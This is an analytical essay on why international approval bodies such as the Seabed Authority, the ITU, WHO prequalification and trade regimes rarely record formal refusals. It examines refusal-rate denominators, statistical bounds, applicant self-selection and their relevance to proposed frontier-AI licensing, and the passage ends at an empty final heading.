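# Why international approval bodies rarely refuse applications

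## What approval bodies decide and what counts as a refusal

An international approval body is an organisation that gives the consent, listing or registration an activity needs, in law or in practice, before it goes ahead. Governments have set up such bodies for deep seabed exploration, satellite radio frequencies, medicines bought by UN agencies, and trade in goods restricted by treaty. Few of these bodies formally refuse many applications. A formal refusal here means a recorded final decision against an application.

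International approval bodies may rarely refuse applications because they approve almost anything, or because screening works well enough that bad applications rarely reach a decision. The reason also matters for AI, because some proposals would have an international body license frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable level of their time), and a licence that every applicant is sure to get does little. Before comparing refusals, it helps to know what each body decides and what counts as a refusal.

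### The bodies

The International Seabed Authority has 172 members (171 states and the European Union) and controls mineral activity on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans. Under its *Consolidated Regulations and Recommendations on Prospecting and Exploration* (2015), anyone who only wants to search for polymetallic nodules (lumps of ore that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper) files a notice. Anyone who wants exclusive rights to explore must submit a plan of work, which the Authority approves before it signs an exploration contract. States and companies sponsored by a state can apply.

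The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission checks whether the applicant has the money and technical ability to carry out its plan, whether it met the terms of any earlier contract, whether the plan protects the marine environment, and whether the area overlaps one already held by someone else. If the application falls short, the Commission explains why and the applicant has 45 days to amend it. If the Commission still opposes it, the applicant has another 30 days to reply. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), the Commission then makes a recommendation and the Council, which has 36 elected members, decides. An approved applicant gets a 15-year contract with the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, and priority over other applicants if it later wants to mine the same area. Mining needs a separate approval, which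 the Authority has not yet given to anyone.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps the Master International Frequency Register, the world's record of who uses which radio frequencies. Only national administrations file with the ITU, usually on behalf of a satellite operator. According to the ITU's account of the rules as they stood after its 2015 conference, an administration first publishes its plans, then negotiates with any country whose systems the new satellite might disturb (the ITU calls this coordination), and finally notifies the ITU of the frequencies to be recorded. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks whether the notice fits the treaty's table of permitted uses and whether the administration completed any required coordination. If the finding is favourable, the Bureau records the frequencies, and other countries must then take them into account when they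 assign their own. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also says a country's international rights come from that recording or from conformity with an agreed frequency plan.

Contested cases go to the Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve part-time members normally meet up to four times a year, according to the ITU. The Board hears appeals against the Bureau and rules on extension requests, in which a state asks for more than the normal seven years to put its satellite frequencies into use. The ITU's *Rules concerning the extension of the regulatory time-limit for bringing into use* allow the Board to grant an extension on two grounds: force majeure, or a delay to another satellite that shares the same rocket. Both kinds of case appeared on an ITU agenda for a Board meeting in 2023, where China wanted more time for one network and the United Kingdom was appealing an unfavourable finding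 on part of another. I would count appeals and extension requests separately, because a state requesting an extension already has a place in the queue, which it can lose if the Board refuses.

WHO prequalification is the World Health Organization's assessment of health products, which UN agencies and other buyers rely on. It began in 1987 to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and now also covers medicines, diagnostics and products against disease-carrying insects. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, researched in 2022, explains that manufacturers apply directly, and in most product groups only for products on which WHO has invited applications. WHO staff check the file for missing documents, assess the evidence, inspect the factory (or rely on a trusted regulator's recent inspection) and add the product to a public list. No council of states votes on the listing. Each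 country's regulator must still authorise the product before it can be sold there, but most international procurement agencies require prequalification in their tenders, so it works much like a licence for manufacturers that depend on those tenders.

The last three regimes in this comparison govern trade, and only states apply to them. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lists species in appendices according to how tightly it restricts trade in them. A member state proposes a change, the secretariat and outside specialists comment, and the Conference of the Parties decides. Moving a species from Appendix I to Appendix II makes commercial trade possible under national permits. Many proposals would instead tighten restrictions, and trade continues if the Conference rejects them, so only the rejection of a proposal to loosen restrictions resembles a refused application.

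Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out substances harmful to the ozone layer, a state can nominate a use for exemption. A technical panel assesses the nomination, and the Meeting of the Parties decides whether to grant it. An exemption lets the state produce or consume a stated quantity of the substance for a stated period.

A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can ask for a waiver, which releases it from one of its trade obligations under set conditions and until a set date. The Ministerial Conference, or the General Council acting in its place, decides on the request, usually after a specialised council has examined it.

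### Who is applying

A state that applies for itself is one of the members that run the approval body, or at least has allies among them. A company that applies alone, as manufacturers do at WHO, is not a member, but its home government can still affect its application because WHO accepts vaccine applications only from countries with a functioning national regulator.

A company with a sponsoring state falls between the two. The state backs the company's application and answers for its conduct. For example, Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited got its approval with Jamaica as its sponsor, according to the press release in DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited’s plan of work for exploration* (2020). A seabed sponsor signs a certificate accepting responsibility under the law of the sea. It can later withdraw its sponsorship, and a contractor that cannot find a new sponsor,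 normally within six months, loses its contract.

Satellite operators are in a similar position, except that the state formally makes the filing. According to the ITU's *e-Submission of Satellite Network Filings* (2018), an operator using the online system submits its filing to its national administration, which can reject it before it reaches the Bureau. A company that needs a state's backing can therefore be rejected at two stages, and an international refusal rate counts only rejections at the second.

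### How an application can end

| Outcome | Meaning | Does it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Returned as incomplete | The body sends the application back because something is missing, without judging its merits | Yes, until the applicant files again |
| Withdrawn | The applicant removes the application before a final decision | Yes, unless the applicant files again or finds another route |
| Deferred | The body postpones its decision, with or without a date, and the application stays pending | Usually, for as long as the deferral lasts |
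| Approved in part or with conditions | The body allows less than the applicant wanted, or attaches terms | Only the part that the body left out |
| Formally refused | The body records a final decision against the application | Yes, unless the applicant has another route |
| Approved in full | The body allows what the applicant wanted | No |

Real procedures don't fit these categories neatly, and "returned" fits worst. An ITU circular on satellite networks with deadlines in the second half of 2026 sorts the notices received into those under examination, those recorded, and those returned after an unfavourable finding. Notices in the last group may have been complete, but the Bureau examined them and found against them. The finding isn't quite final, because the administration can finish its coordination and resubmit, and in some cases the Bureau will record the frequencies under special conditions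 without full coordination. Someone counting refusals could reasonably include or exclude these notices, but has to say which.

Withdrawals are ambiguous too. Some applicants withdraw because they expect a refusal, while others are only correcting their paperwork. The ITU's filing system, for example, lets an administration withdraw a filing and resubmit it with extra attachments. Counting every withdrawal as a refusal would therefore overstate how strict the Bureau is.

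The effect of a deferral depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to an application if the body cannot agree or does not act. The Seabed Authority's Council may postpone a decision while its members keep negotiating, but an application that the Commission has recommended for approval is normally approved if the Council takes no decision within 60 days. Where the default is no approval, an open-ended deferral can have the same effect as a refusal without anyone voting to refuse.

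Partial approvals can be counted in more than one way. The British appeal of 2023 concerned only some of the frequencies of one satellite system, O3B-C. The result is one partly successful filing if we count systems, but a mix of approvals and refusals if we count frequencies.

Even a formal refusal stops an activity only if the applicant cannot go ahead through another authority or without approval. A manufacturer that fails WHO's assessment can still sell wherever a national regulator allows it. An administration whose satellite frequencies don't conform to the rules can avoid having its notice returned at the first check by undertaking not to interfere with frequencies that do. Whether seabed miners can bypass the International Seabed Authority is disputed. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a mining firm, announced that its American subsidiary had begun an application under United States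 law. The Authority maintains that commercial mining of the international seabed without its authorisation would violate international law, even for a state such as the United States that never ratified the law of the sea convention.

### Choosing the denominator

The refusal rate is the number of formal refusals divided by the number of applications, and "applications" can mean several things. Take an invented body that receives 100 filings. It returns 15 as incomplete and accepts 85 for review. Applicants withdraw 20 of those 85, the body formally refuses 3, and it approves 62. Its refusal rate is then:

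- 3 per cent of all filings (3 out of 100)
- 3.5 per cent of filings accepted for review (3 out of 85)
- 4.6 per cent of filings decided (3 out of 65)

All three figures are correct and look low, yet 38 per cent of the filings did not end in approval. That 38 per cent is probably the more useful number for a company deciding whether to apply, though some of those 38 filings may come back later and succeed. The 4.6 per cent measures how often the body itself refuses at the final stage.

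The withdrawals are the most open to interpretation. If all 20 of those applicants had continued and been refused, the body would have refused 23 of the 85 filings it reviewed, or 27 per cent. If all 20 withdrew to fix their paperwork, none of the withdrawals replaced a refusal. Deferral can also distort the figures. If the body had deferred its three worst cases instead of refusing them, its refusal rate would be zero on every denominator, although those three activities would still be waiting for approval.

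### Five explanations for a low rate

A low refusal rate has at least five possible explanations. Applicants who expect to lose may not apply. Others may withdraw after filing, or negotiate changes the body requests that turn a likely refusal into an approval. Voting rules may favour approval by requiring more support to block an application than to pass it. A body that relies on applicants for money, work, data or expertise may be reluctant to turn them away for fear of losing that support. And when the applicant is a state, refusing it can hurt the voting states politically.

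A low refusal rate is consistent with both good and poor screening. Suppose one body receives 97 sound applications and 3 unsound ones, and refuses only the 3 unsound ones. A second body receives 60 sound applications and 40 unsound ones, and refuses only 3 of the unsound ones. Both report a refusal rate of 3 per cent, although the second approved 37 applications it should have refused. The rate does not show how many applications deserved refusal.

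Several explanations can apply at once. For example, a body known to negotiate fixes may attract weaker applicants. A reputation for strictness may deter them, so a strict body may refuse fewer applications than a lenient one. Telling the explanations apart requires other evidence: who considered applying but didn't, how applications changed between filing and decision, whether the final vote followed the technical advice, who pays for the body's work, and whether companies that apply alone fare worse than states.

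## How often seabed, spectrum, medicine and trade bodies refuse

Only the seabed regime's record supports the claim that it rarely refuses applications, and that evidence is weaker than it looks. WHO mostly publishes how many products it listed, which leaves out the manufacturers that failed. The ITU's separate reports on satellite filings can't be combined into a refusal rate. Among the trade regimes, CITES probably rejects too many requests for its refusals to be called rare.

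The main sources are the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026), WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), which is its annual report for 2025, and ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The table covers only first applications, not requests to extend something the applicant already holds.

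| Regime | Period | Applications | Known outcomes | Refusal rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed exploration | 2001 to mid-2026 | At least 33 | 31 contracts in force, 2 applications without a contract, no known refusal | 0 of 31 | International Seabed Authority |
| Satellite filings | Early 2026 | Not established | Coordination requests take 14 months to process | Not established | ITU |
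| WHO: diagnostics | 2025 | 26 received | 13 listed, many of them probably filed earlier | Unknown | WHO |
| WHO: snake antivenoms | To the end of 2025 | 33 received | 3 recommended, 27 under assessment, 3 unexplained | 0 to 50 per cent of those decided | WHO |
| WHO: mpox tests (emergency listing) | August 2024 to November 2025 | 16 received | 12 listed, 4 unexplained | 0 to 25 per cent of those received | WHO |
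| WHO: medicines | 2025 | Not established | 32 listed | Unknown | WHO |
| WHO: vaccines | 2025 | Not established | 9 listed | Unknown | WHO |
| Methyl bromide exemptions, CITES proposals, WTO waivers | All years | Not established | Approvals, partial approvals and rejections all occur | Not established | None |

### The seabed count

At the end of January 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force. Nineteen were for polymetallic nodules, eight for polymetallic sulphides (metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the seabed) and four for cobalt-rich crusts, which grow on underwater mountains. The oldest date from 2001.

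The list of 31 contracts in force understates the number of applications, because it leaves out contractors that have since given up their contracts. Brazil's geological survey, for example, signed a crusts contract in 2015 and later gave it up, so the Authority has approved at least 32 plans of work. The list also lags behind the Council's decisions. The Council approved an Indian application for sulphides in July 2024, but the contract entered into force almost 14 months later, in September 2025.

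The bigger problem is that the list omits applications that failed or are still pending. At least two are missing for this reason. One is a second Indian application, for cobalt-rich crusts. The International Seabed Authority's *29th Session Selected decisions and documents* (2025), which covers the Council's 2024 meetings, includes this application among the Council papers. It contains a Council decision on India's sulphides but none on its crusts, and no contract for the crusts was in force in January 2026.

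The other comes from Impossible Metals Bahrain, which wants to explore for nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific where 17 of the 19 nodule contracts lie. According to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session*, the Commission reviewed the application early in 2026 and planned to keep examining it between meetings. The company then notified the Authority of material changes. Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026) reported that in July the Commission put off the updated application until its next session. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* also described the application as pending and noted that the Authority had approved no further exploration licences.

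Including Brazil's, there have been at least 34 applications, of which 32 were approved and two are unresolved. No formal refusal has come to light. This is weaker evidence than a published count of refusals would be, because the Authority's status reports track contracts. If the Council had refused an application in 2008, or the applicant had withdrawn it, a 2026 status report would not show it.

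By January 2026, eight contractors had applied to extend their nodule contracts by five years. The May update to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) records that the Council had approved six. The Commission was working through the applications in the order they arrived and had not yet reached the last two, from a German government institute and Nauru Ocean Resources, so these figures should not be read as a 75 per cent approval rate. In July the Commission recommended approving both, together with a newer Chinese request.

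The Council has granted 21 extensions to the contractors now on the list, including six in March 2026. Adding these to the 31 contracts would make the sample look bigger, but mostly by counting the same few contractors again. Seven contractors received 20 of the extensions, and Germany's institute received the other. The Council also has less to decide when it considers an extension, since it has already approved the contractor once.

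### What no refusals in 31 cases can prove

If every application has the same chance *p* of refusal and the decisions are independent, the chance of no refusals in 31 applications is (1 − *p*)³¹. Even a body that refuses one application in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of refusing none of the 31.

| True chance of refusal per application | Chance of no refusals in 31 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 73 per cent |
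| 2 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The usual one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the refusal chance *p* at which there would be no refusals in 31 cases only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)³¹ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31), or about 9.2 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of 9.7 per cent.

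The 9.2 per cent bound rules out high refusal rates with reasonable confidence, but it cannot distinguish a body that refuses 1 per cent of applications from one that refuses 7 per cent. It also doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the bound. To say that, we would need to assume how likely each rate was before looking at the record.

Both starting assumptions are also generous. The first seven contracts, which began in 2001 and 2002, went to "pioneer investors" that had registered their claims before the Authority existed. The 1994 Agreement treated their plans of work as approved once they had filed the required documents, so the Council had little chance to refuse them. Without those seven, the sample falls to 24 and the upper bound rises to 11.7 per cent.

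The decisions aren't independent either. Only 21 contractors hold the 31 contracts. The China Ocean Mineral Resources Research and Development Association, the government of India and the government of South Korea have three each. Once the Council has accepted that a contractor has enough money and technical skill, it will probably do so again when that contractor next applies. Counting each contractor once gives an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the refusal rate.

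The Authority would need 59 applications without a refusal to bring the upper bound on its refusal rate below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. At the pace of the last 25 years, reaching 299 would take more than two centuries, including those 25 years.

So "rarely refuses" fits the seabed record if "rarely" means less than roughly one in ten. The estimate applies to the kind of applicant that has come forward so far. A poorly funded company with a bad plan might be much more likely to be refused, and this calculation would not show that.

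### WHO counts the products that pass

In 2022 the Global Health Technologies Coalition and the Duke Global Health Innovation Center published an outside review of WHO prequalification. According to Santos and Fletcher (2022), in *Despite Reforms, WHO 'Prequalification' Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent*, one of its criticisms was that WHO did not provide comparable data on how many applications it received and reviewed each year. WHO had listed an average of 47 medicines, 12 vaccines and 8 diagnostics a year since 2010, but the review could not report how many had failed.

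WHO has since become more open, but only in places. Its performance indicators for the last three years give these numbers of newly prequalified products:

| Product type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines | 46 | 48 | 32 |
| Active ingredients for medicines | 13 | 21 | 12 |
| Vaccines | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Diagnostics | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Products against disease-carrying insects | 4 | 7 | 9 |
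| Immunisation devices | 37 | 22 | 21 |
| Total | 112 | 121 | 96 |

The total fell by about a fifth in 2025, but that isn't evidence that WHO became stricter. The department lost 35 experienced staff that year after funding cuts, so WHO may have had fewer people to assess files. Manufacturers may also have sent fewer applications or taken longer to answer WHO's questions. Without the number of applications, we can't tell why the total fell.

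The headline claims also need checking against the tables. WHO reports 75 per cent growth in prequalified insect-control products between 2024 and 2025, but its indicators show a rise from seven to nine, or 29 per cent. The number rose by 75 per cent the year before, from four to seven, so WHO may have used the wrong year.

Most of the other indicators measure speed, and they also leave out applications that failed. In 2025, for example, 91 per cent of newly prequalified medicines that went through a full assessment met WHO's target of 270 days for its own share of the work. That figure covers only medicines that passed, so a manufacturer that gave up after three years, or that WHO turned down, would not lower it. WHO's *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* (2024), which covers the prequalification unit's work in 2023, likewise compares products listed and time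 taken with targets, but does not give the number of applications received, withdrawn or refused.

WHO does count incoming requests when they concern products that are already listed. In 2025 it received 138 requests to change prequalified vaccines, closed 120 and had 62 under review at year end. (The last two figures total more than 138 because they include requests from earlier years.) Publishing the same figures for new applications would answer most of the outside review's complaint, especially if WHO split the closed applications into listed, withdrawn and refused.

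For diagnostics, WHO now publishes some of these figures. It received 26 new applications in 2025 and prequalified 13 products. This doesn't mean the approval rate was 50 per cent, because the median diagnostic that passed in 2025 had taken 468 days, so many of the 13 must have been submitted in 2024 or earlier. Most of the 26 will get their answer in 2026 or 2027. To find the approval rate, WHO would have to follow those 26 applications until each one had ended.

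The figures for snake antivenoms come closer to showing what happened to a set of applications. WHO assesses the risks and benefits of these products under a separate procedure, which can end in a recommendation to buyers. It is still assessing all nine applications for products for the Middle East and North Africa and all eight for South-East Asia. Of the 16 for sub-Saharan Africa, it has recommended three and is still assessing ten.

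That leaves three African applications that WHO's annual report does not explain. WHO's refusal rate for the six applications it has finished with could be anywhere from 0 per cent, if the manufacturers withdrew all three, to 50 per cent, if WHO refused them all.

Mpox tests went through emergency listing, a faster procedure for outbreaks. More than 70 manufacturers expressed interest after WHO invited applications in August 2024. By November 2025, WHO had received 16 dossiers and listed 12 products. The other four may have failed or still been under review, so WHO had refused at most a quarter of them. More than 50 of the interested manufacturers had not submitted a dossier, far more than WHO could have refused.

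WHO published something close to an approval rate for one other process, a risk assessment for products outside prequalification. In 2025 an expert panel reviewed ten diagnostics for neglected tropical diseases, and WHO's programme for those diseases recommended eight of them for limited purchase and use. Ten cases are too few to estimate the underlying failure rate precisely (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent), but they show that WHO's experts sometimes withhold a recommendation.

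WHO publishes more than it did in 2022, but the outside review's complaint still applies to medicines and vaccines, because their performance indicators cover only products that passed. These figures therefore don't show whether WHO rarely refuses applications. Formal refusals could equally be rare because most weak applications stall or drop out before WHO has to decide.

Better data may become available. In May 2025 WHO opened an online portal where manufacturers can file applications and follow their status, and it planned to make the portal compulsory in early 2026. WHO could then use the portal's records to publish the outcome of every application.

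### Satellite filings

Calculating a refusal rate for the ITU would mean tracking one year's filings to the end and counting how many the Radiocommunication Bureau returned as not receivable, found unfavourable, cancelled for unpaid fees, or recorded. The Bureau's Director covers several of these matters in his reports to the Radio Regulations Board, but under separate headings and for different sets of filings.

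Unpaid fees are one example. ITU minutes from 2014 show that the Director gave the Board a list of filings the Bureau had cancelled for non-payment, along with statistics on coordination requests it had removed. ITU records show that in late 2017 he told the Board there had been no cancellations for non-payment. The Board's November 2025 decisions show that late payment is still a regular item in the Director's reports.

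These cancellations probably shouldn't count as refusals, because the Bureau cancels an unpaid filing whatever its technical quality. An operator that has lost interest in a satellite can also let its filing lapse by not paying, which makes non-payment closer to a withdrawal.

The Bureau also has a backlog. In March 2026 the Director told the Board that the Bureau was taking 14 months to process and publish coordination requests, although the rules set a limit of four. He said the wait had been getting shorter since May 2025 and hoped that new staff would reduce it further. ITU's *Satellite network filings*, a secretariat paper on fees, describes significant increases in the volume and complexity of filings.

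When filings are increasing, delays in examining them can make the Bureau look more lenient than it is. Suppose it receives 1,000 filings one year and 1,200 the next, takes a year to examine each one, and finds against 10 per cent. In the second year it would issue 100 unfavourable findings, all on first-year filings. Dividing these by the 1,200 new filings would give a rate of 8.3 per cent instead of 10. Faster growth or a longer delay would widen the gap.

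The Board's agenda is a poor guide to first filings. Its March 2026 meeting had nine items on requests for more time to put satellite frequencies into use, from Japan, South Korea, Spain, Oman, Iran, Italy and the United Kingdom, and another on a request to cancel the entry of a small satellite called KSU_CUBESAT. All of these concern networks already in the system. Advanced Television's *ITU toughens up on late satellites* reports that the Board rejected extension requests from Luxembourg and Papua New Guinea, which also belong to this later stage.

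The ITU's Bureau returns notices after unfavourable findings, as the circular on 2026 deadlines shows, and this seems to be an ordinary part of its work. Without a count that follows the same filings throughout, it is unknown whether those findings add up to 2 per cent of filings or 30 per cent, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the ITU rarely refuses.

### The trade regimes

The three trade regimes are harder still to put in one column, because their decisions often end somewhere between yes and no.

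Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that still needs the pesticide methyl bromide nominates a number of tonnes for a use such as treating soil before planting strawberries. The parties can approve a smaller amount. If they approved 60 tonnes for each of ten 100-tonne nominations, the refusal rate would be zero by nominations and 40 per cent by tonnes. The rate by tonnes better reflects how strict the parties were, so counting only nominations would overstate the applicants' success.

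Requests for WTO waivers can also end in less than the applicant asked for, or in no decision. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked for a broad waiver of intellectual property rules for products against COVID-19. In June 2022 ministers agreed on a much narrower measure on vaccine patents. They left open whether to extend it to tests and treatments, and members later failed to agree on that. Someone counting refusals could record this case as granted, mostly refused, or partly undecided.

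CITES is the most likely exception to the idea that international bodies rarely refuse applications. This is hard to see in its overall figures because they count proposals for tighter controls as well as requests for permission. The parties adopted 46 of 52 proposals to change the species lists at the 2022 conference in Panama, but many of the 52 were for tighter controls.

Some of the best-known proposals to loosen controls failed. The parties rejected a proposal from southern African states to ease the limits on trade in elephant ivory, and another from Eswatini to allow trade in rhino horn. Those two rejections at a single conference outnumber all the rejections in 25 years of the seabed record. The parties accepted Namibia's request to loosen controls on its white rhinos, but only for hunting trophies and live animals for conservation.

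These three proposals are famous because people fight over elephants and rhinos, so they aren't a representative sample of proposals to loosen trade restrictions. Proposals for less contested species may pass easily. Calculating a proper refusal rate would require sorting every loosening proposal from several conferences, including the one in 2025, into adopted, amended, withdrawn and rejected. It would also require a rule for classifying proposals like Namibia's, where the parties allowed some kinds of trade but kept the ban on horn.

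## Weak applicants who never apply

An approval body can refuse only the applications it receives. Self-selection, in which companies likely to be refused choose not to apply, is hard to study because a company that never applied leaves no record.

### When applying is worth the cost

A profit-minded applicant applies if the chance of approval (*p*) times the value of approval (*V*) exceeds the cost of applying (*C*), that is, if *p* > *C*/*V*. The cost includes the fee and everything else the applicant spends to get a decision, such as tests and staff time. The value is how much more the applicant gains with approval than from its next-best option, so it is smaller for a manufacturer that can sell the same product elsewhere without approval.

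An invented body has 100 possible applicants. Forty are strong, with a 98 per cent chance of approval, and 60 are weak, with a 5 per cent chance. Applying costs 2.5 million dollars, and approval is worth 20 million. A weak applicant can expect to gain 5 per cent of that 20 million, or 1 million, which doesn't cover the cost of applying. Only the 40 strong applicants file, and the body refuses 2 per cent of them.

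If approval is worth 100 million, a weak applicant's expected gain rises to 5 million and all 100 applicants file. On average the body refuses 57 of the weak applicants and 0.8 of the strong ones, or 58 per cent of the total. The body's standard hasn't changed, but an outsider who saw only the two refusal rates would probably think the body had become much stricter.

The same rule gives the effect of changing the cost or the standard:

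| Value of approval | Cost of applying | Chance of approval, strong | Chance of approval, weak | Who applies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.5 million | 98% | 5% | 40 strong | 2% |
| 100 million | 2.5 million | 98% | 5% | All 100 | 58% |
| 100 million | 6 million | 98% | 5% | 40 strong | 2% |
| 100 million | 2.5 million | 95% | 2% | 40 strong | 5% |
| 20 million | 2.5 million | 99% | 15% | All 100 | 51% |

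In the fourth row, the body has tightened its standard, and its refusal rate is 5 per cent instead of 58 because weak applicants no longer think it worth applying. In the last row, it has relaxed its standard, which has attracted weak applicants who used to stay away, and it refuses half of all applicants.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example for medicines and credits earlier work by the economist Aleksey Tetenov. In the example, a clinical trial costs 10 million dollars, and a drug passes 5 per cent of the time if it is useless and 80 per cent of the time if it works. If approval brings in 100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses 5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings in 1 billion, the same company gains 40 million on average. If 20 useless drugs are then submitted for every effective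 one, 56 per cent of approved drugs will be useless, even though the regulator refuses about 91 per cent of applications. With a stricter test that useless drugs pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, companies with useless drugs would again lose money on average by running the trial.

All this assumes a yes-or-no decision. In the example that opens *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator instead decides how widely a company may market its treatment. The chance of a narrow approval then raises the expected gain from applying, so weak applicants have more reason to try.

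The rule also assumes that applicants care only about the average result. A small manufacturer that would go bankrupt if it lost 2.5 million might not apply even with good odds. Bates and colleagues show that when a test makes bluffing unprofitable on average, cautious companies with useless products also stay out, but some cautious companies with good products may stay out as well. As *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out, a regulator sees data only from companies that apply, so the companies' attitude to risk affects how often the regulator makes mistakes.

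Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model companies that choose whether to apply and how large a trial to run. For any given standard, they find that only companies whose products are better than a certain cut-off apply. Loosening the standard lowers the cut-off. The authors count a good product whose maker never applied as a regulatory error, just like a good product that the regulator rejected. The risk of this error is greatest for cheap medicines and medicines for rare diseases, where revenue is low compared with the cost of trials. A body with very few refusals may therefore have deterred good applicants as well as bad ones.

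### When the regulator adjusts to who applies

In these examples the regulator sets a test and sticks to it. A regulator may also change how it treats applications once it has worked out who is likely to file them. The political scientists Carpenter and Ting modelled this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007).

Their model has two players, a regulator and a firm with one product. Neither knows exactly how good the product is, but the firm knows whether it is a more or less promising type. The regulator knows only how common each type is. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains its quality, *x*, and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the lowest quality it wants on the market. The regulator would therefore turn down some products that the firm would want to sell.

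In each of the first two periods, the firm can submit the product, abandon it, or pay for an experiment whose result everyone can see. In the third period, it must either submit the product or abandon it. Submitting also has a cost, and the regulator then accepts or rejects the product. The more promising type meets the regulator's standard after one successful experiment, while the less promising type needs two.

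A firm with no successes never submits, because it would certainly be refused, while a firm with two is always approved. Refusals can occur only among products with one success, where the regulator can't tell a promising product from a weaker one that got lucky. If too many products are weak for the regulator to approve all of these submissions, it rejects some at random, just often enough that a firm with a weak product gains nothing on average by continuing. Real regulators don't decide at random, but a firm that can't predict how reviewers will read a mixed record is in much the same position.

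The more it costs to submit an application, the fewer refusals the regulator needs to deter weak applicants. Suppose a firm has a weak product, with one success and then one failure, and approval would be worth 20 million to it. If submitting costs 4 million, the regulator can accept 20 per cent of such products, because the firm's expected gain of 4 million only covers the cost. If submitting costs 16 million, the regulator can accept 80 per cent and the firm still gains nothing on average. The higher cost therefore lets the refusal rate for these products fall from 80 to 20 per cent.

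Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can keep the worst products from being submitted, but cannot screen out those just below its standard. They also find that a higher submission cost leads to more bad approvals, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and accepts more often.

The second conclusion is the opposite of the result in the table, where raising the cost to 6 million removed every weak applicant. The invented body kept the same standard whatever applicants paid, while Carpenter and Ting's regulator became more trusting as the cost rose. A high fee could lower an international body's refusal rate either by deterring weak applicants or by making the body more trusting, but only deterring weak applicants would improve its approvals.

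Carpenter and Ting tested the model with data on the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials, companies had submitted only 2,789, or 16.7 per cent, so the agency had no chance to refuse the rest. This shows how much sorting can take place before a regulator makes any decision. The figure doesn't measure self-selection, because some of the unsubmitted drugs were still in development and companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

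Carpenter and Ting's statistical tests covered only approved drugs, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals. The model predicts that after long development, large firms should get fewer bad products approved than small ones, and the data mostly fit this prediction. The signs of a bad approval included later safety warnings and withdrawal from foreign markets. The evidence on submission costs is weaker. Carpenter and Ting treated a 1992 law that sped up reviews as a cut in the cost of submitting, and found that faster reviews were associated with fewer bad approvals. The result was statistically significant on only one of two measures, and they acknowledge that better methods of detecting drug hazards could also explain it.

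### The parallel with treaty compliance

By the mid-1990s, several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had already made a similar argument about treaties. They found that states mostly comply even though punishment is rare. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and that advice and technical help work better than sanctions.

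Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to make. States rarely put years of effort into an agreement they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that most treaties require little. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

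Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They also point out that most of the reduction in ozone-depleting gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so perfect compliance with it would have been weak evidence that it changed anything.

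One reply is that some deep treaties have worked without enforcement. The strategic arms treaties around the end of the Cold War cut the nuclear warheads they covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, because the comparison is with what the Soviet Union had been building, and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

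Another reply is that many treaties solve coordination problems, in which each state gains by following a rule as long as the others do. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if most regulation were like this. The reply partly applies to the ITU, because an operator that ignores agreed frequencies risks interference with its own signals.

Compliance can also be high when a rule is demanding. From 1978 an international convention required oil tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space, and compliance was almost perfect. Downs and colleagues attribute this partly to enforcement, because ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the ship's operator about 20,000 dollars.

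The states that write an approval body's standard may have set it where their own applicants would pass, in which case weak applicants have no reason to stay away. Researchers can check this by finding out how much successful applicants had to change or spend to qualify. If they would have done the same things anyway, the standard is probably undemanding, and self-selection isn't needed to explain the lack of refusals.

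### What keeps applicants out in practice

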